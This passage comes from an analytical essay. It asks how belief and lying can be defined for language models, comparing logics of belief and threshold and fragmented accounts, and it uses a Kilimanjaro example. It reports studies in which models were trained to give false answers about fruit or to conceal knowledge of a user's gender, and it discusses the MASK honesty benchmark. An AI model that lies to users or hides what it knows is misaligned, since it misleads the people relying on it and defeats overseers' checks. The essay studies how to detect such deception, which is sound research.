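All the forms of omniscience therefore return, and so does the problem of Maya, who said in good faith that her impossible map would work. Her network counterpart would always believe that this statement is false. However, this closure comes from how Leitgeb assigns neurons to sentences. He defends his rules partly by arguing that a rational network should believe what follows from its beliefs, which is again the normative defense of omniscience.

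The spread of activity does help with Tom, who hadn't worked out that the pharmacy was closed. We can store "on Saturday afternoons, the pharmacy is normally closed" in the connections and turn on the neurons for "it is Saturday afternoon". Until activity spreads, the network has both pieces of information but doesn't believe that the pharmacy is closed. If we instead represented the conditional as one of its current beliefs, it would believe the conclusion immediately.

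### Who decides what the neurons mean

In all these examples, the researchers assign the meanings. Kisby and colleagues take the meanings of the basic sentences as given and call this "a major unresolved empirical issue". Giordano and Theseider Dupré note that the meaning of hidden neurons, those between input and output, is usually unknown.

The proofs can't determine what a network's neurons represent. If we swap the labels of the "flies" and "has wings" neurons in Leitgeb's network, the connections stay the same and every theorem still holds, but under the new labels the network believes that penguins fly and have no wings. The rules for compound sentences are also a choice. In their first paper, Kisby and colleagues assigned a conjunction every neuron assigned to either of its parts, but in their second they assigned it only the neurons that both parts share.

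Researchers could try to find the patterns with tools like probes, and then test Leitgeb's rules as predictions. For example, the pattern for "p and q" should contain the pattern for p and be the same as the pattern for "q and p". The probes of Dies and colleagues gave different probabilities for those two orders, which is a bad sign for the second prediction, although the probes measured truth and not the patterns for particular sentences.

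### Conditionals and beliefs

On a poster about their second paper, *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (2024), Kisby, Blanco and Moss write that the spread of activity contains information about "conditional beliefs". This is reasonable if the phrase refers to, say, what the network would conclude about an animal it took to be a bird. Believing the general statement "birds normally fly" seems to require more. Someone might expect each bird she sees to fly without ever having considered the generalization.

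The difference matters for lying because the definition requires the speaker to believe ¬σ. Leitgeb's language for normic beliefs contains only conditionals, without their negations, so a network can lack the belief that birds normally fly but can't believe that it's false. Under this definition, the network could never lie about what birds normally do. The language also has no sentences about the network's own beliefs, so it can't express axioms 4 and 5.

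For beliefs about particular animals, the problem is instead that the network believes whatever we put into it. Balkenius and Gärdenfors noticed that a network sometimes drops part of its input, and remarked that it "does not always believe what it sees". They prevented this by holding the input neurons on, as the later work also does. But a language model has to process "Sydney is the capital of Australia" to deny it. If the model has a pattern for that sentence, the pattern could be active while the model reads, doubts or quotes it, so an active pattern isn't enough for belief.

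### The distance to language models

The theorems about conditionals also rely on assumptions that language models don't satisfy:

| | Networks in the theorems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | On or off, or between 0 and 1 | Any real number |
| Activation function | Never decreases | Often decreases over part of its range, as the common function GELU does |
| Connections | Fixed weights for each input | Attention makes the influence of one token on another depend on the text |
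| Learning | None, or Hebbian | Backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce errors in the output |
| Meanings | Given by the researcher | Mostly unknown |

Some of these differences may be temporary. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) describes training towards a desired output as a series of inferences in a many-valued logic, although its formulas describe the values in the layers and when to stop training, not what the network believes. Kisby and colleagues hope eventually for a first-order logic of networks that have continuous activations and learn by backpropagation. To apply such a logic to a language model's beliefs, we would still have to find out which activations represent which sentences, and how the model's activations differ between believing a sentence and only reading it.

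## Lying defined with weaker notions of belief

In BIC, a speaker lies if they communicate σ, believe ¬σ and intend the hearer to believe σ. Since the definition requires only one belief, B¬σ, we can keep everything else and replace B with each weaker notion of belief in turn.

Suppose a user planning a holiday in Kenya asks a language model which mountains to climb there. The model recommends Kilimanjaro and says that it is in Kenya. (It is in Tanzania.) Let σ be "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya", and assume that the model intends the user to believe it. Researchers then collect three pieces of evidence about what the model believes:

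- When they ask "Is Kilimanjaro in Kenya?", it answers that Kilimanjaro isn't, which affirms ¬σ.
- When they ask "Kilimanjaro is one of Kenya's mountains, isn't it?", it answers yes, which affirms σ.
- A probe gives σ a credence of 0.3 and ¬σ a credence of 0.7.

### Did the model lie?

If both answers express beliefs, KD45 can't describe this speaker, because axiom D rules out believing both σ and ¬σ. If we keep only the answer to the plain question, the model lied, and if we keep only the answer to the leading one, it was sincere. But then our choice of evidence decides the verdict, not the logic. Awareness logic has the same difficulty as long as the speaker considers at least one world possible. Removing a sentence from the awareness set would remove one of the beliefs, but the model has just answered questions about both sentences.

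An impossible world can have both σ and ¬σ on its list. The model then believes both all the time, so its statement was both a lie and sincere. Levesque's situations and belief bases with no consistency requirement lead to the same result. This result accurately reflects the evidence but doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the model was deceiving them.

If the model's beliefs are fragmented, whether it lied depends on which fragment was active when it recommended Kilimanjaro. The model lied if the fragment behind its plain answer was active, but was sincere and mistaken if the fragment behind its answer to the leading question was. The user's question was worded differently from both earlier questions, so neither answer shows which fragment was active. As in the Sydney case, researchers could continue the user's conversation with a related question, such as which country issues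 the climbing permits. The answer "Tanzania" would suggest that the model lied, and "Kenya" would suggest that it was mistaken.

This approach works well for people. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lucille, who is in the same position as Jack with his neighbour's name. She says "I don't know" when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. If she had believed in every context that the name was Gretl, and had always known what she believed, her "I don't know" would have been a lie. It wasn't, because she couldn't recall the name when she said it. Andreas Stokke takes a similar view of insincerity. According to *Lying and Insincerity*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a speaker is insincere if she consciously believes that her statement is false,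 even if her unconscious beliefs support it. There is no accepted test for conscious belief in a language model, so the active fragment is the nearest substitute.

With algorithmic belief, the same statement counts as a lie if the query is the plain question and as sincere if it is the leading question. Researchers choose the query afterwards, whereas an active fragment is meant to describe the speaker at the time.

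### How confident a liar has to be

Threshold belief depends only on the credences, not on the two answers. At a threshold of 0.65, the model believes ¬σ, so it lied. At 0.8, it believes neither σ nor ¬σ, so its statement was bullshit.

Philosophers face the same choice with human speakers. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, imagines a politician, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction although he thinks it probably doesn't. Several conditions on the liar's belief are possible, and they disagree about our model:

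| Condition | Verdict if the speaker's credence in σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| The speaker fully believes that σ is false | Not a lie |
| The speaker believes that σ is false or probably false | Not a lie, if "probably" means at least 0.75 |
| The speaker is more confident in ¬σ than in σ | A lie |
| The speaker doesn't believe σ | A lie |

Marsili defends the comparative condition, that the speaker is more confident in ¬σ than in σ. If lying required full belief in ¬σ, George wouldn't be lying, and if it required thinking σ probably false, someone only slightly less confident than George wouldn't be lying either. Requiring only that the speaker doesn't believe σ would count bullshit as lying. *Lying more or less* also treats the usual belief condition as too strong. With the comparative condition, we don't have to choose between confidence thresholds such as 0.65 and 0.8.

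However, it gives odd results for compound statements. Suppose a guide tells a visitor that the café is open, that the bus will be on time and that it won't rain. She gives each statement a credence of 0.7 and treats them as independent. Each statement is sincere on its own, but her credence that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 0.34. If she joins them with "and", she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true, so she has lied. A threshold of 0.65 has the same consequence. This can't happen in BIC, where Sakama and colleagues prove that a conjunction of sincere statements is always sincere.

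Krauss proposed a different condition, that the speaker expects the hearer's credence to become less accurate, judged by the speaker's own. If the user's credence in σ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it moves further from the model's 0.3, and the statement can be a lie. But if the user was already certain of σ, the statement couldn't make their credence any less accurate, so under this condition it wouldn't be a lie. Marsili makes this objection in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* with an example in which Kermit knows that there are cookies in a jar but tells Elmo that there are none, which Elmo already believes. Kermit is clearly lying, so the objection seems right.

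In *Gradual Lies*, Jung (2026) argues that lying comes in degrees, because belief does and because speakers can commit to a statement more or less strongly. On a view like this, the model told a moderate lie, and "I think Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" would have been a milder one. Marsili holds that sincerity comes in degrees but lying doesn't. Treating lying as a matter of degree would at least prevent a small change in a probe's output from turning a lie into bullshit. But a probe's output isn't necessarily the model's credence, since an output of 0.7 could come from a poor probe applied to a confident model.

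### What each notion preserves

The table shows whether each notion of belief guarantees certain properties that lying has in BIC. It also shows whether each notion allows Maya, who believes in good faith that her impossible map works, to be sincere.

| Notion of belief | Did the model lie? | No lie is sincere | A lie joined to a sincere statement is a lie | Liars believe they are lying | Maya can be sincere |
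|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD45 | No verdict | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Awareness | No verdict | yes | no | no | no |
| Impossible worlds | It lied and was sincere | no | no | no | yes |
| Fragments | Depends on the active fragment | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Algorithmic belief | Depends on the query | no | no | no | yes |
| Threshold of 0.65 | Yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Threshold of 0.8 | No, it was bullshitting | yes | yes | no | no |

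The entries for fragments apply within a single context, and those for thresholds assume coherent credences.

The two notions that allow Maya to be sincere guarantee none of the other properties. But we could ensure that no lie is sincere just by forbidding belief in both a sentence and its negation, which doesn't require closure.

If we weaken only belief, some honest speakers still count as liars, because communication and intention in BIC are also closed under logical consequence. Suppose the host believes that 113 guests came and says in good faith that the number of guests wasn't prime. Since 113 is prime, his statement entails that the number wasn't 113. In BIC he also communicates this consequence and intends his hearer to believe it, and he believes that it is false. He therefore counts as lying about the number of guests, even on a notion of belief that doesn't make him believe that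 113 is prime. To avoid this, we have to give up closure for communication and intention too. In Maya's case, we also have to let speakers communicate contradictions.

### Belief as acceptance

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors define belief by how an agent acts. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state the definition as follows. An agent believes φ if:

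1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

This is also called accepting φ. The definition applies to one proposition at a time, so, unlike interpretationism, it doesn't require us to work out the agent's other beliefs.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate it with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It observes its own strength, then defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees only this move and wants to attack only if the army is weak. A weak army would prefer to retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats.

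When a weak army defends, the opponent doesn't attack. It also wouldn't have attacked if it had observed that the army was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the army was weak. By the definition, the opponent falsely believes that the army is strong.

On this account, an agent deceives another about φ if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes φ, and the first agent doesn't believe φ. The weak army meets these conditions, but it doesn't meet the stricter condition for lying, that it believes φ is false. It would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak, so by the definition it has no belief about its own strength, although it has just observed it. Requiring only that the deceiver doesn't believe φ lets the weak army count as deceiving, but also removes the distinction between lying and bullshit.

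Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, adapted the definition to language models. They treat a model as observing φ when its prompt contains a text that implies φ. Then they change the text to imply ¬φ and compare the answers:

| Answer when the text implies φ | Answer when the text implies ¬φ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| φ | ¬φ | The model is honest |
| ¬φ | φ | The model is lying |
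| φ | φ | Its belief can't be identified |
| ¬φ | ¬φ | Its belief can't be identified |

Hofstätter and colleagues applied this test to models they had trained with a judge that rewarded false answers about fruit. After reading that apples have low potassium, a version of GPT-3.5 answered that they are known for high potassium. After reading that apples have high potassium, it answered that they "are not a good source of potassium". The researchers count this as lying. The example is not entirely clear, because the second question was whether apples have low potassium and the answer began with "No".

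A model that reliably contradicts a text must be processing the text's content, but it may only have learned in training to reverse its answers about fruit. Smith and colleagues compare such conditioned responses to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without thinking about what they will believe. A model with a reflex like this could pass the test for belief without meeting the intention clause.

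We could test the Kilimanjaro model by giving it one text that places the mountain in Kenya and another that places it in Tanzania. If the model firmly believes the mountain is in Tanzania, it may answer "Tanzania" both times, and the test will then detect no belief. So the test is worst at detecting a model's firmest beliefs.

When a model's answers don't change, Hofstätter and colleagues look at its choices instead. Their GPT-3.5 kept answering that bananas are green whatever the text said. They asked it whether a father should paint a banana or an apple with his daughter, whose favourite colour is yellow, and it chose the apple, consistent with its statement. But when an artist wanted a splash of yellow in a still life, it chose the banana. Whether the model was lying about bananas therefore depends on which scenario we use.

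*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) uses a similar test for intention. If a user reports having a heart attack, GPT-4 might tell them to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming and GPT-4 recommends aspirin instead, then it intended its first answer to make them call one. In our case, the user could say they already believe σ, and we could check whether the model still asserts it. But this might change what the model believes. A liar might also repeat a falsehood to someone who already accepts it, as Kermit did.

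### A stable belief about one proposition

A definition of lying could require much less than a logic of belief. On a local definition, a speaker who says σ is lying if, in that context, they have a stable belief that σ is false and they intend the hearer to believe σ. Their other beliefs can be incoherent. To apply this to a language model, researchers would choose in advance a set of wordings for a question about σ, then ask them in copies of the conversation.

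| Answers across the wordings | Verdict on saying σ |
|---|---|
| Accepts ¬σ and rejects σ | A lie |
| Accepts σ and rejects ¬σ | Sincere |
| Says that it doesn't know | Bullshit |
| No stable pattern | No verdict |

When asked about Kilimanjaro, the model affirmed σ once and ¬σ once, so we cannot yet tell whether it lied. If it affirmed ¬σ under 18 of 20 wordings of the question, and σ only under the two most leading ones, it would be reasonable to conclude that it lied.

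*The MASK Benchmark* already works in roughly this way. It establishes a model's belief with several neutral questions, then gives the model a reason to lie and compares the answers. But its neutral questions test for belief in a different context, which was the problem when Gemini answered as Qwen. Smith and colleagues think that asking in several wordings is often enough to find out what a model believes in a given context, unless the model keeps up a lie there. Researchers then need evidence other than its answers.

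Cooney trained some models to work out the user's gender and deny knowing it. On new tasks that invited the models to use this information, their behavior depended on the user's gender 60 to 78 percent of the time. This is evidence that the models had a belief about the user's gender, and it doesn't require them to be consistent about anything else.

The local definition handles most of the difficult speakers well. It counts Maya, Tom and the host as honest, provided that we judge each only on the sentence they said. It doesn't classify Nora, who believes both that her brother has repaid his loan and that he hasn't, if her answers vary with the wording. No lie is sincere, because a liar has to reject σ as well as accept ¬σ. A model that contradicts itself on one subject, such as albatrosses, can still lie about another, such as Kilimanjaro.

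The first problem is with compound statements. Suppose the model has a stable belief that Kilimanjaro isn't in Kenya, but says that it is in Kenya and is Africa's highest mountain. With closure, this is automatically a lie. On the local definition, we have to test the whole sentence separately, and the model's answers may be unstable. For "and" we can test each part instead, but this doesn't work for "if". The model might say, "If you stay in Kenya, you can still climb Kilimanjaro." It may have no view on whether the user will stay in Kenya, so the lie is in the connection between the two parts.

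The local definition also excludes some lies whose falsehood is only implied by the speaker's other beliefs. For example, a model might say that every mountain on a list is in Kenya while believing that Kilimanjaro is on the list and that Kilimanjaro is not in Kenya. With closure, the model has lied, but on the local definition it has lied only if it also rejects the general statement. This is right for a speaker who hasn't noticed the conflict. But asking the model about the general statement may prompt it to notice, and researchers may then mistake an oversight for a lie.

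Someone who doesn't want to go to Paul's party may hint at an excuse by saying "I have to work", hoping the host will infer that work is the reason they won't come. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke holds that such statements are misleading but aren't lies, since the speaker could add without contradiction that they might come anyway. The local definition doesn't count the hint as a lie, but neither does the original, so this is no disadvantage of the local definition.

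A deeper objection is that a stable answer may not express a belief at all. Cooney gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, might now believe that it is green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. To tell these apart, we need to check at least a few consequences. Ward and colleagues did this with simple triples, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", counting how often models that accepted the first two statements also accepted the third. For Kilimanjaro, researchers could ask about permits, visas and the nearest airport. So the definition can't be entirely local, but checking a few consequences chosen in advance still requires far less than closure.

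Finally, the local definition doesn't require liars to believe that they are lying, so a model could lie and then sincerely deny it. Some philosophers want to require this belief. In Marsili's later version of the comparative condition, the speaker "takes herself to be more confident" that the statement is false, so a probe's output of 0.7 for ¬σ wouldn't be enough. But language models' reports about themselves are unreliable. When Cooney asked Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals, training to conceal things and gaming its evaluations, it said they applied to it on 17 to 27 percent of the questions, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. It therefore seems better not to require self-knowledge for lying, at least when the aim is to find false statements that a model has the information to correct.
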